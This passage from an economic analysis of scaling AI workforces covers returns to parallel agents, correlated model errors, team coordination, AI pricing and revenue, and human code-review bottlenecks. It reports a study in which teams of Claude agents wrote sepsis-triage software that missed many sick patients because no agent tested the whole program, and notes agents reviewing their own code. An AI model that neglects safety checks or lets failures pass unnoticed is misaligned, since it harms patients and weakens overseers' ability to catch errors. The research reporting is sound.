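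Many tasks also allow partial success. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran up to 100 agents on 12 such tasks, which included writing faster programs for AI chips and turning a mathematical proof into computer-checkable form. Each agent had 12 hours and could score its own work automatically. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of a large number N of agents can expect to score about:

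*μ + σ·√(2 ln N)*

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. On one machine learning task in this study, single agents averaged 52 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 12. The exact version of the formula predicts a best score of 70 for 10 agents, close to the measured 69, and predicts 82 for 100 agents and 90 for 1,000. Across the 12 tasks, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement from about 100 agents.

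The formula also suggests that extra copies of a better model can be worth less. GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model than the one in the main experiment, scored high on these tasks, but its scores varied little from run to run. Because σ is small, additional runs can raise the best score only slightly.

### Recognizing a correct answer

A correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. Bay and Yearick found that 88% of the problems had a correct answer somewhere among the attempts, but choosing the most common answer to each problem got only 45% right. Accuracy reached that level after about 64 attempts and hardly changed afterwards. On the remaining problems, the model gave a wrong answer most often, so further attempts only made that answer more certain to win the vote.

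Even when a learned method chooses among the attempts, adding more attempts may not produce more correct choices. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) doubled the number of attempts at a set of hard problems from 8 to 16. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 60% to 69%, but the share for which the method picked a correct answer stayed at 38%.

The checker has to be very reliable on the problems where many copies help most. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also one in ten wrong answers. If the copies make 1,000 attempts at a problem and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the checker accepts about 10 correct answers and 99 wrong ones.

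Some fields have much better checkers. A program can be run against a set of tests, and proof-checking software can verify a formal proof. In mathematics, companies have also used very large numbers of agents on one problem. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In drug discovery, by contrast, the check is often a laboratory experiment, so more candidate drugs mean a longer queue for the laboratory.

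### Copies make the same mistakes

Voting works well when voters make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

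A correlation of 0 between two models' errors means that one model's mistake says nothing about whether the other will err, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine different models that judged the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

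*independent votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]*

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.39, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models at that correlation could never raise this figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all fail on less than one.

Adding weaker models can make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got 91%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of them.

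Copies of one model share all their training. In Bay and Yearick's data, the correlation between the success of two attempts at the same problem was 0.40, almost entirely because the model found the same problems hard every time. The 256 attempts at a typical problem amounted to only about 13 different answers. People also find some problems harder than others, but Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. These findings support the earlier concern that Amodei's millions of copies may overlook the same things.

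Giving the copies different approaches can help. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns whether or not the agents used the same model. It attributed the remaining gains to variety among correct lines of reasoning, and found that variety among wrong ones did not reliably help.

### Which tasks gain from teams

Agents can also share their findings while they work. Wang and colleagues gave teams of ten agents a shared forum and found that on most tasks one team beat the best of ten separate agents. On a hard proof task, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100, while a team of ten averaged 23. Using ten times as many agents, by running ten such teams and taking the best result, more than doubled the team score to 55.

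Making one team larger worked less well than running several smaller teams. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, the best of ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher than a single team of 100. The team of 100 scored below even a single team of 64. Agents copied one another's solutions, which spread good ideas in small teams but left large teams with too little variety. The researchers ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

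*AgentFugue* (2026) found a similar limit on difficult web searches. Each agent's own results stopped improving once the team had about five agents, but the combined answer kept getting better up to eight, the largest size tested.

The largest comparison of one agent with several is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It covers nine models in four kinds of teams on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The last two columns give the change in success rate relative to one agent.

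| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis splits easily into parts. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings and a third studies their operations. The Minecraft task requires making an object in a few steps that depend on one another. Teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, then used up their budget on messages.

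Across all six sets, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. They tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead. But this can't fully explain why teams did worse in Minecraft, since single agents did even better on the office tasks, where the drop from using teams was much smaller.

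Teams and single agents in this study had the same total computing power, so each team member had less than a single agent. The results therefore show when dividing a fixed amount of computing power helps. A country with more chips could give every team member as much as a single agent had. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, before developers trained many models to work in teams.

Zarov and colleagues trained a model to work in a team, in which one copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. Compared with a single copy, the full team raised scores from 24% to 39% on a test of advanced mathematical proofs and from 38% to 43% on a finance test, but it did not help with coding. The same arrangement lowered the scores of two other models, which had not had this training, on 12 of 16 tests each.

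Most of the gain came from extra computation, not from teamwork itself. When one copy was allowed to think longer and produce as much text as the whole team, it achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain. But the team reached a similar score in about a third of the time. That speed helps when people or machines are waiting for the answer, but matters little if the next step is a six-month clinical trial.

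### When no agent takes charge of the whole

Dividing a task can also leave nobody responsible for the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight programmers.

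With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Better models did not consistently have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The teams' sepsis software was also cheaper to use, and because low cost conflicted with safety, the gap partly reflects a different choice between the two.

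Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. Differences in those three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, although the link was weaker for news recommendations. The calculation is statistical and relies on another Claude model to identify the behaviors from transcripts, so it doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the whole gap.

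Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Together, these steps brought the sepsis teams up to the level of a single agent. The same steps worked on most of the other tests, though one model's news recommendations still fell 8 points short.

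Conflicts over shared resources cause further losses. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had agents work for different people who shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

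Larger groups were also less active. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen, though the groups also had different jobs. Adding an agent as leader improved the groups' results, and groups of four and eight outperformed the single agent when the leader was told to rank jobs by value.

The problem was sometimes easier to fix. In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents arranged urgent appointments 71% of the time, compared with 84% for a single agent. Clearer instructions, such as telling agents to book the patient before ending the call, raised the separate agents' success rate to 95%.

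Identical agents can also waste a shared resource by all making the same sensible choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. They could complete eight jobs if they split up correctly. After learning that one service had started working again, all nine sometimes chose it, leaving the other idle and completing fewer jobs than if each had chosen at random with the right odds.

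### What a fixed task leaves out

None of these agents had to wait for a cell culture, a building permit or a shipment of parts. The patients were records in a file, and the clinic was a program. Because the outside world was fixed or simulated, the experiments measure duplicated work and failed coordination, but they can't be used to estimate how much a shortage of machines or permits would reduce the value of another AI worker.

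A few studies come closer, because their agents need chips to run experiments. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four separate agents scored 21% higher than one on a programming contest problem, but did no better at improving the training of a small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested teams that run scientific experiments on computers and found that the largest team was never the best. It recommends using only as many experimenting agents as the available computing power can keep busy.

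Experiments on a single task can also understate the value of extra copies, because a country with more AI workers can take on more tasks. The largest teams in these comparisons had 100 members, while a leading country may run tens of millions of AI workers, most of them on separate tasks.

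## Market data: what buyers pay for more AI work

A customer who buys AI work by the hour should keep buying until one more hour is worth no more than it costs. The price therefore roughly equals the value of the last hour bought. That value reflects the delays and shortages of real work, which experiments on a single task leave out. When the price falls, the extra amount customers buy shows how quickly the value of additional work declines.

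Suppose the price falls from $10 an hour to $1. A company that bought 100 hours at the old price, for $1,000, might respond in either of these ways:

- It buys 2,000 hours for $2,000. The last hour is worth a tenth as much as before, but only after a twentyfold increase in quantity.
- It buys 300 hours for $300. Tripling the quantity was enough to cut the value of the last hour tenfold.

Rising spending after a price cut therefore means that marginal value falls slowly, and shrinking spending means that it falls fast. If AI work is a small part of all costs and the other inputs stay fixed, the CES formula gives:

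*new spending ÷ old spending = (old price ÷ new price)^(σ − 1)*

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is about 1.3 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. By the same reasoning, the falling share of business income that goes to computers pointed to a σ below 1. The formula assumes that the product and the number of customers stay the same, but for AI both are changing quickly.

### How fast the price is falling

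*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a September report written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains the method, which was to find the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

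Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

However, customers often buy a better model at a similar price, and most don't buy the cheapest one that matches last year's best. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with test scores to estimate how the price of a given capability changed across all models on sale. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but didn't fall in the last six months of that period. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) grouped models by price instead, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) used test scores, as Epoch AI did.

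| What the study follows | Fall per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given score | 92% | Roodman |
| Cost of reaching a given score | 80–90% | *The Price of Progress* |
| Models under $0.50 per million input tokens | 47% | Du |
| Models at $0.50 to $5 | 36% | Du |
| A given capability, across all models on sale | 40% | Zhu |
| The same model over time | 7% | Zhu |

Du found no steady decline for models priced above $5. But grouping models by price hides part of any decline, because a model that becomes cheap enough moves into a lower-priced group.

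The price per completed task would be more useful than the price per token, since a model that generates more reasoning uses more tokens. Zhu could not establish that the price per task has fallen at constant quality. But the data were thin and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so they don't contradict the 13-fold figure. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that none of these measures includes the retries, checks and human approval that open-ended work needs.

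### What customers spend

Spending has risen steeply. Anthropic's revenue reached nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times what it was a year earlier, according to Kitson's *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (2026). OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion, almost three times what it was a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In the table below, the earlier OpenAI figures and Anthropic's second-quarter figure are estimates based on reported growth rates.

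| Revenue, in billions of dollars | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.4 | 11.6 | 17 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10 |
| Both | 4.8 | 18.4 | 27 |

The combined figure is better for this test because customers switch between the two companies. OpenAI's third-quarter growth, for example, followed aggressive price cuts that may have drawn customers away from Anthropic.

Combined spending rose 5.6-fold in a year. With Epoch AI's 13-fold fall in price, the formula gives a σ of 1.7. With Zhu's 40% fall, it gives 4.4, because a much smaller price cut has to explain the same rise in spending. The gap between these estimates suggests that something other than price caused much of the increase.

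Chip rents avoid the problem of changing quality, since an H100 is the same chip every year. In mid-October 2026, customers paid $2.74 an hour to rent one, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74 an hour, renting this 2022 design around the clock costs about $24,000 a year. Even the H200, which is newer than the H100, ran only a small fraction as many agents as Nvidia's GB300. If extra AI work were nearly worthless, owners would have trouble renting out such old chips at all.

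Anthropic also seems to be short of compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed its $567 million operating loss for the quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Both facts suggest that AI work is still worth a lot at today's quantity. They are weaker evidence of how fast its value is falling, because one month's rent doesn't show a trend and customers also rent chips for training.

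The heaviest known users are OpenAI's researchers. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day, or about $600,000 over a working year. That use had risen fourfold since mid-August, much faster than any estimate of falling prices could explain. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so the last dollar of use, measured at list prices, may be worth less than a dollar to the company.

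Revenue in the United States and China provides a rough comparison between a large AI workforce and a small one. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The gap in compute is similar. The United States has seven times as much as China when chips are counted by location, and fourteen times as much when they are counted by owner. If the value of extra copies fell quickly, Chinese companies should earn much more per chip than American ones. But Chinese companies give many of their models away, so their revenue understates what the models are worth to users.

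### Other reasons for higher spending

Better models probably account for much of the growth. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, although Zhu found no fall in the price of a given capability over those months. Customers evidently bought more at the same price, perhaps because new models could do tasks that older ones could not. OpenAI's researchers also used AI more as the company's agents completed more tasks without help.

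What we can infer about σ from the spending figures depends on the size of this shift. If σ were 0.5, Zhu's price decline alone would have reduced spending by 23%. To produce the actual growth, better models and new customers would have had to raise spending about sevenfold in a year, or 20-fold with Epoch AI's price decline. A sevenfold increase is plausible for an industry whose largest seller more than doubled its revenue in one quarter at unchanged prices, so the data do not rule out a σ of 0.5.

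New customers can hide diminishing returns even if the models stay the same. Suppose 100 companies spend $1,000 each on AI in one year, and 500 companies spend $1,100 each the next. Total spending rises 5.5-fold, although each of the original customers spends only 10% more. AI adoption is still spreading. In an August 2026 survey listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

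AI companies also lose money, so they may be selling AI work below cost. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, more than its revenue. Much of that money presumably went to research and training, so the loss doesn't prove that each hour of AI work sells for less than it costs to provide.

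Even if it did, the test would still measure what the work is worth to customers, because someone who pays $1 for an hour values it at $1 or more regardless of who covers the rest. But the last hours sold would be worth less than the cost of the chips and electricity they use, and customers would buy fewer of them once the subsidy ended. Monthly subscriptions are a bigger problem for the test. Extra use costs a subscriber nothing up to the plan's limit, so some of it may be worth almost nothing.

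Some AI spending is based on expected future returns. A company may pay for AI tools that don't yet save it money so that its staff can learn to use them. AI companies spend much more on this basis. Epoch AI reports that investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of American GDP by early 2026. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. These sums reflect what the companies expect AI work to be worth, and those expectations could be wrong.

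Growth has slowed recently. According to Nolan, Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year. But OpenAI's revenue was at an annual rate of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Landymore reports that insiders blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2, and customers who had not increased their spending.

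This could be an early sign that existing customers have enough AI work at its current quality, or they may have taken their additional business to Anthropic. Two months of one company's revenue is too little data to tell which.

### A workforce ten or a hundred times larger

We could learn little about a much larger AI workforce even from perfect data on today's spending, because spending on AI is still a small fraction of what people earn for similar work. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of American GDP, which would be roughly $10 trillion a year. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $108 billion a year, about 1% of that amount, and some of it comes from other countries.

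Suppose, as in the earlier example, that AI copies do 1% as much cognitive work as people and can replace them one for one. The table shows how far the value of a copy falls as the number of copies grows and everything else, including the human workforce, stays fixed.

| Number of copies | Fall in value, σ = 0.5 | Fall in value, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 11% | 3% |
| 100 times today's | 63% | 19% |
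| 1,000 times today's | 98% | 46% |

Customers who buy more AI work today mostly use it to replace human work or to do small jobs that were not worth a person's time. Their response to lower prices shows how easily AI can do those tasks, whereas σ here measures how easily cognitive work of any kind can make up for a shortage of laboratories, factories or permits. The value of a copy hardly depends on σ until copies do a large part of all cognitive work.

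The 1% figure may understate how close that point is. AI work often costs less than the human work it replaces, so AI's share of the work is larger than its share of spending. If the same work costs a tenth as much when AI does it, copies already do about 10% as much work as people. In software, where companies use AI most, the share is probably higher, and returns should diminish there first. But copies can't yet replace people one for one. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*).

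The number of AI copies is growing fast enough to test these predictions soon. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold last year, and at that rate it would grow a hundredfold in about three years. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents on the best models, which would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Stewart calls it an open question whether there will be enough demand for these agents.

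## Data from companies: human review and the right to decide

When a company gives a job to an AI worker, someone usually needs to answer the worker's questions, check its results or approve its next step. The number of people who can do this grows far more slowly than the number of AI workers.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) offers a simple way to calculate the limit. In its model, workers attempt routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable person. Economists call this management by exception. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors in the 1920s, said he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

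Suppose each agent finishes one task an hour and passes up a share *e* of its tasks, and each of those takes *h* hours of a person's time. With *n* agents, the person needs *n·e·h* hours of work for every hour that passes. Since only one hour is available, the limit is:

*agents per person = 1 ÷ (h × e)*

If h is 0.1 hours, or six minutes, one person can supervise 100 agents that each send a tenth of their tasks to a person for review, but only 10 agents if every task needs checking. A workforce ten times as large needs either ten times as many supervisors or agents that each send a tenth as many tasks for review. Faster agents don't help, because an agent that finishes ten tasks an hour takes up as much of the supervisor's time as ten agents that each finish one.

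Suppose a country runs 60 million AI workers around the clock, as in the earlier example based on chip sales. If each task took six minutes to review, checking everything would occupy 6 million people at any moment, which would require about 25 million people working 40-hour weeks. That is a quarter of the roughly 100 million Americans who do knowledge work. An AI workforce ten times larger would need 250 million reviewers, more than the total number of American knowledge workers. If those AI workers sent only a tenth of their tasks to people for review, 25 million reviewers would again be enough.

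Running out of supervisors matters less if agents can do useful work alone. Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is plentiful, so some agents have no human help and fail at the problems they can't solve. If an agent can solve 90% of problems and an expert 98%, an agent with access to the expert completes 0.98 tasks an hour and one without completes 0.90. The value of another copy falls by only about 8% once every expert is busy. But this result requires that agents recognize the problems they can't solve and that failures do no harm. If agents confidently submit wrong work, people have to check everything the agents submit.

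### Where the extra code goes

Software companies provide the best data on this limit because they record nearly every step of their work. A programmer or an agent submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to double their completed changes within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. By April 2026 the company labeled about 90% of its changes as written by AI. The number of changes submitted per active developer was 2.1 times what it had been in early 2025, and the company's total had grown 3.1-fold. The paper estimates that AI alone raised output per developer by a factor of at least 1.5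 and at most the full 2.1.

The number of people reviewing changes grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19% to 84%. People still reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, or 1.6 times as many per reviewer, but much of this increase was approval without comment. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote something fell from 39% to 21%. The number of such reviews still rose about 1.7-fold, barely faster than the number of reviewers. Careful review per person had therefore hardly changed, as the formula would predict if h is hard to reduce.

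Defects did not visibly increase. Engineers later undid about the same share of changes as before, although this measure misses outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

Other companies kept having people read the code, and changes waited longer for approval. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares companies that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from an analytics platform for engineering teams. The November version of the paper covers 655 companies and about 720,000 engineers, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). After a company adopted agents, its engineers submitted 36% more pull requests, and the time from submission to approval rose by 56%. Reviewers wrote 39% more comments per change. The companies also put 23% less labor into coding and 43% more into review, the bottleneck. Bug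 reports did not change significantly. Woodruff cautions that companies paying for this kind of analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

Reports on other companies also show reviewers falling behind. At Meta, changes per developer rose 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell, according to Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026). Faros AI, which sells developer analytics, compared the periods of lowest and highest AI use at its clients, which employ 22,000 developers. Its figures, reported in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), show that the median time in review rose more than fivefold and that 31% more changes went through without review. That comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods, so Chen and Stratton's 56% is the more reliable estimate.

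Open-source projects often depend on volunteers and can't easily hire more reviewers. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that projects closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent about ten times faster than those from people, but it did not establish whether anyone had read them closely. Some projects now refuse most outside contributions, so another unknown AI worker adds nothing to them, however good its code is. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes any pull request from a contributor whom no maintainer has vouched for.

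### How much more software gets finished

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code turns into finished products. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the increase at each stage of production, from first to last, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete tools suggest code as a person types, while interactive agents write and edit it under the person's supervision.

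| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding autonomous agents brings the combined effect of all three kinds of tool to 180% more commits and 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues then fitted a CES formula in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The autocomplete data fit best with a σ of 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. At that value, the ceiling formula from the production models implies that unlimited code would raise the number of files by at most 59%. Each later stage would reduce the gain, leaving only 9% more releases. Interactive agents exceeded that limit, probably because they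 also help with commits and pull requests. AI workers evidently add more when they take on later stages than when they write more code.

The estimate of σ is rough because it comes from one kind of tool and assumes that σ is the same at every stage and that people don't move their time to the bottlenecks. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. A project that publishes a new version every month may put more into each version instead of publishing more often.

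The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find and try them.

Results for whole companies are similar but may be improving. In the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper, which covers 718 companies, agents raised lines of code by 30%. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Total employment did not change significantly either. The November version, which adds five months of data, finds 44% more code and 13.7% more finished tasks, though the increase in tasks is only borderline significant. Better agents may explain the difference, but the sample of companies also changed.

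The company that He and colleagues studied paid much more for each additional change. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while changes per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Part of the spending increase came from developers switching from another tool, whose cost is not included in these figures, and the typical change also became larger. Even so, the gap is hard to explain unless the value of each additional dollar fell steeply.

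Companies may need time to reorganize before they see the full benefit of AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that those that adopted industrial AI became less productive at first and gained only later. The company that He and colleagues studied also came close to its target only in the tenth month.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. According to Woodruff, software output in their model rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341%.

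### Automating the check and keeping the decision

Some reviews exist only because the agent might be wrong, and companies can drop them as models become reliable. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies can already drop human code review. According to the paper, agents can find defects, enforce standards and share knowledge within a team more cheaply than human reviewers, while compulsory human review only appears to provide assurance. The paper presents no new data, but many companies are moving in that direction. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote, according to Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026). A company that sells AI review tools sponsored the survey.

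An agent that checks its own work is likely to miss its own mistakes, as the experiments on correlated errors suggest. So far, there is also little evidence that automated review saves people time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up. The people with the longest queues may be the most likely to try the tools, so this doesn't prove that the tools are useless.

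Better AI models don't remove the need for human review where the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. If one of these systems identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, nobody may act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each confirmation takes six minutes, one person-hour clears at most five matches, however accurate the system is. These duties are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). People also have the final say on many other decisions, including approving new drugs and, in many armed forces, approving targets.

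Companies also set such limits by choice. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. An agent that follows such a code stops when it lacks permission, and the task waits until someone with authority is free.

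Some employers have tightened their rules after problems with AI. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-written changes had caused outages, and that the company now requires a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code, which returns e to 1 in the formula for that code.

Requiring a person's signature limits how much an AI workforce can do only if the signer takes time over each approval. Someone who approves a change in 36 seconds can approve 100 an hour, while someone who takes six minutes can approve 10. Legal liability discourages quick approvals because it gives signers a reason to read first. Governments and companies can also change their rules far faster than they can build laboratories or power stations. A country with fewer AI workers could therefore get more work from each by requiring fewer approvals, but more errors would go undetected.

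### Knowledge that stays inside the company

Reviewers are also scarce because their work depends on knowing the company. In Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 83% of the reviews. A new employee takes time to acquire that familiarity, much of which is tacit knowledge that people learn from experience and can't fully write down. An AI worker also starts without it, since its training data probably did not include the company's private files, and running more copies of the same model doesn't supply that knowledge. Scientific American notes that developers still have to step in where a business has unusual needs that the training data don't reflect.

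In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer similarly suggests that AI tools can speed up slow processes as long as the processes don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

The results from He and colleagues fit this explanation. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code collections the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Older code tends to contain more decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down. However, the newer collections also used more modern technology, which AI tools may handle better.

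Access to a company's records can probably make up for some of the missing knowledge. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support staff who used an AI assistant trained on past support conversations. The staff resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved most, which suggests that the assistant passed on some of what their best colleagues knew. But the study compared staff with and without the assistant, so it can't show how much a general model would have achieved without those conversations.

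A better test would use the same agents in every team but give them access to the company's files only in some teams, chosen at random. The result would matter for the value of a large AI workforce, because knowledge that one copy can use is available to all of them. A company that has written down how it works could therefore raise the output of every copy without buying more chips.

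## Records from research: fields with and without slow experiments

In software companies, an AI worker's output waits for a colleague to read it. In much of science, it waits for cells to grow or patients to recover. In mathematics there is often almost no wait, because a computer can check the work.

### Proofs and codes

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that such software has removed a critical bottleneck in mathematics by making results easy to check, so AI may speed up formal fields first.

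Several results from late 2026 support this. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that on October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a Lean version. The conjecture had been open since 2002 and concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a Lean proof. Although people still have to confirm that a formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, they don't have to read the failed attempts.

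In cryptography, much depends on how easily a result can be checked. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, one easy to verify and one hard.

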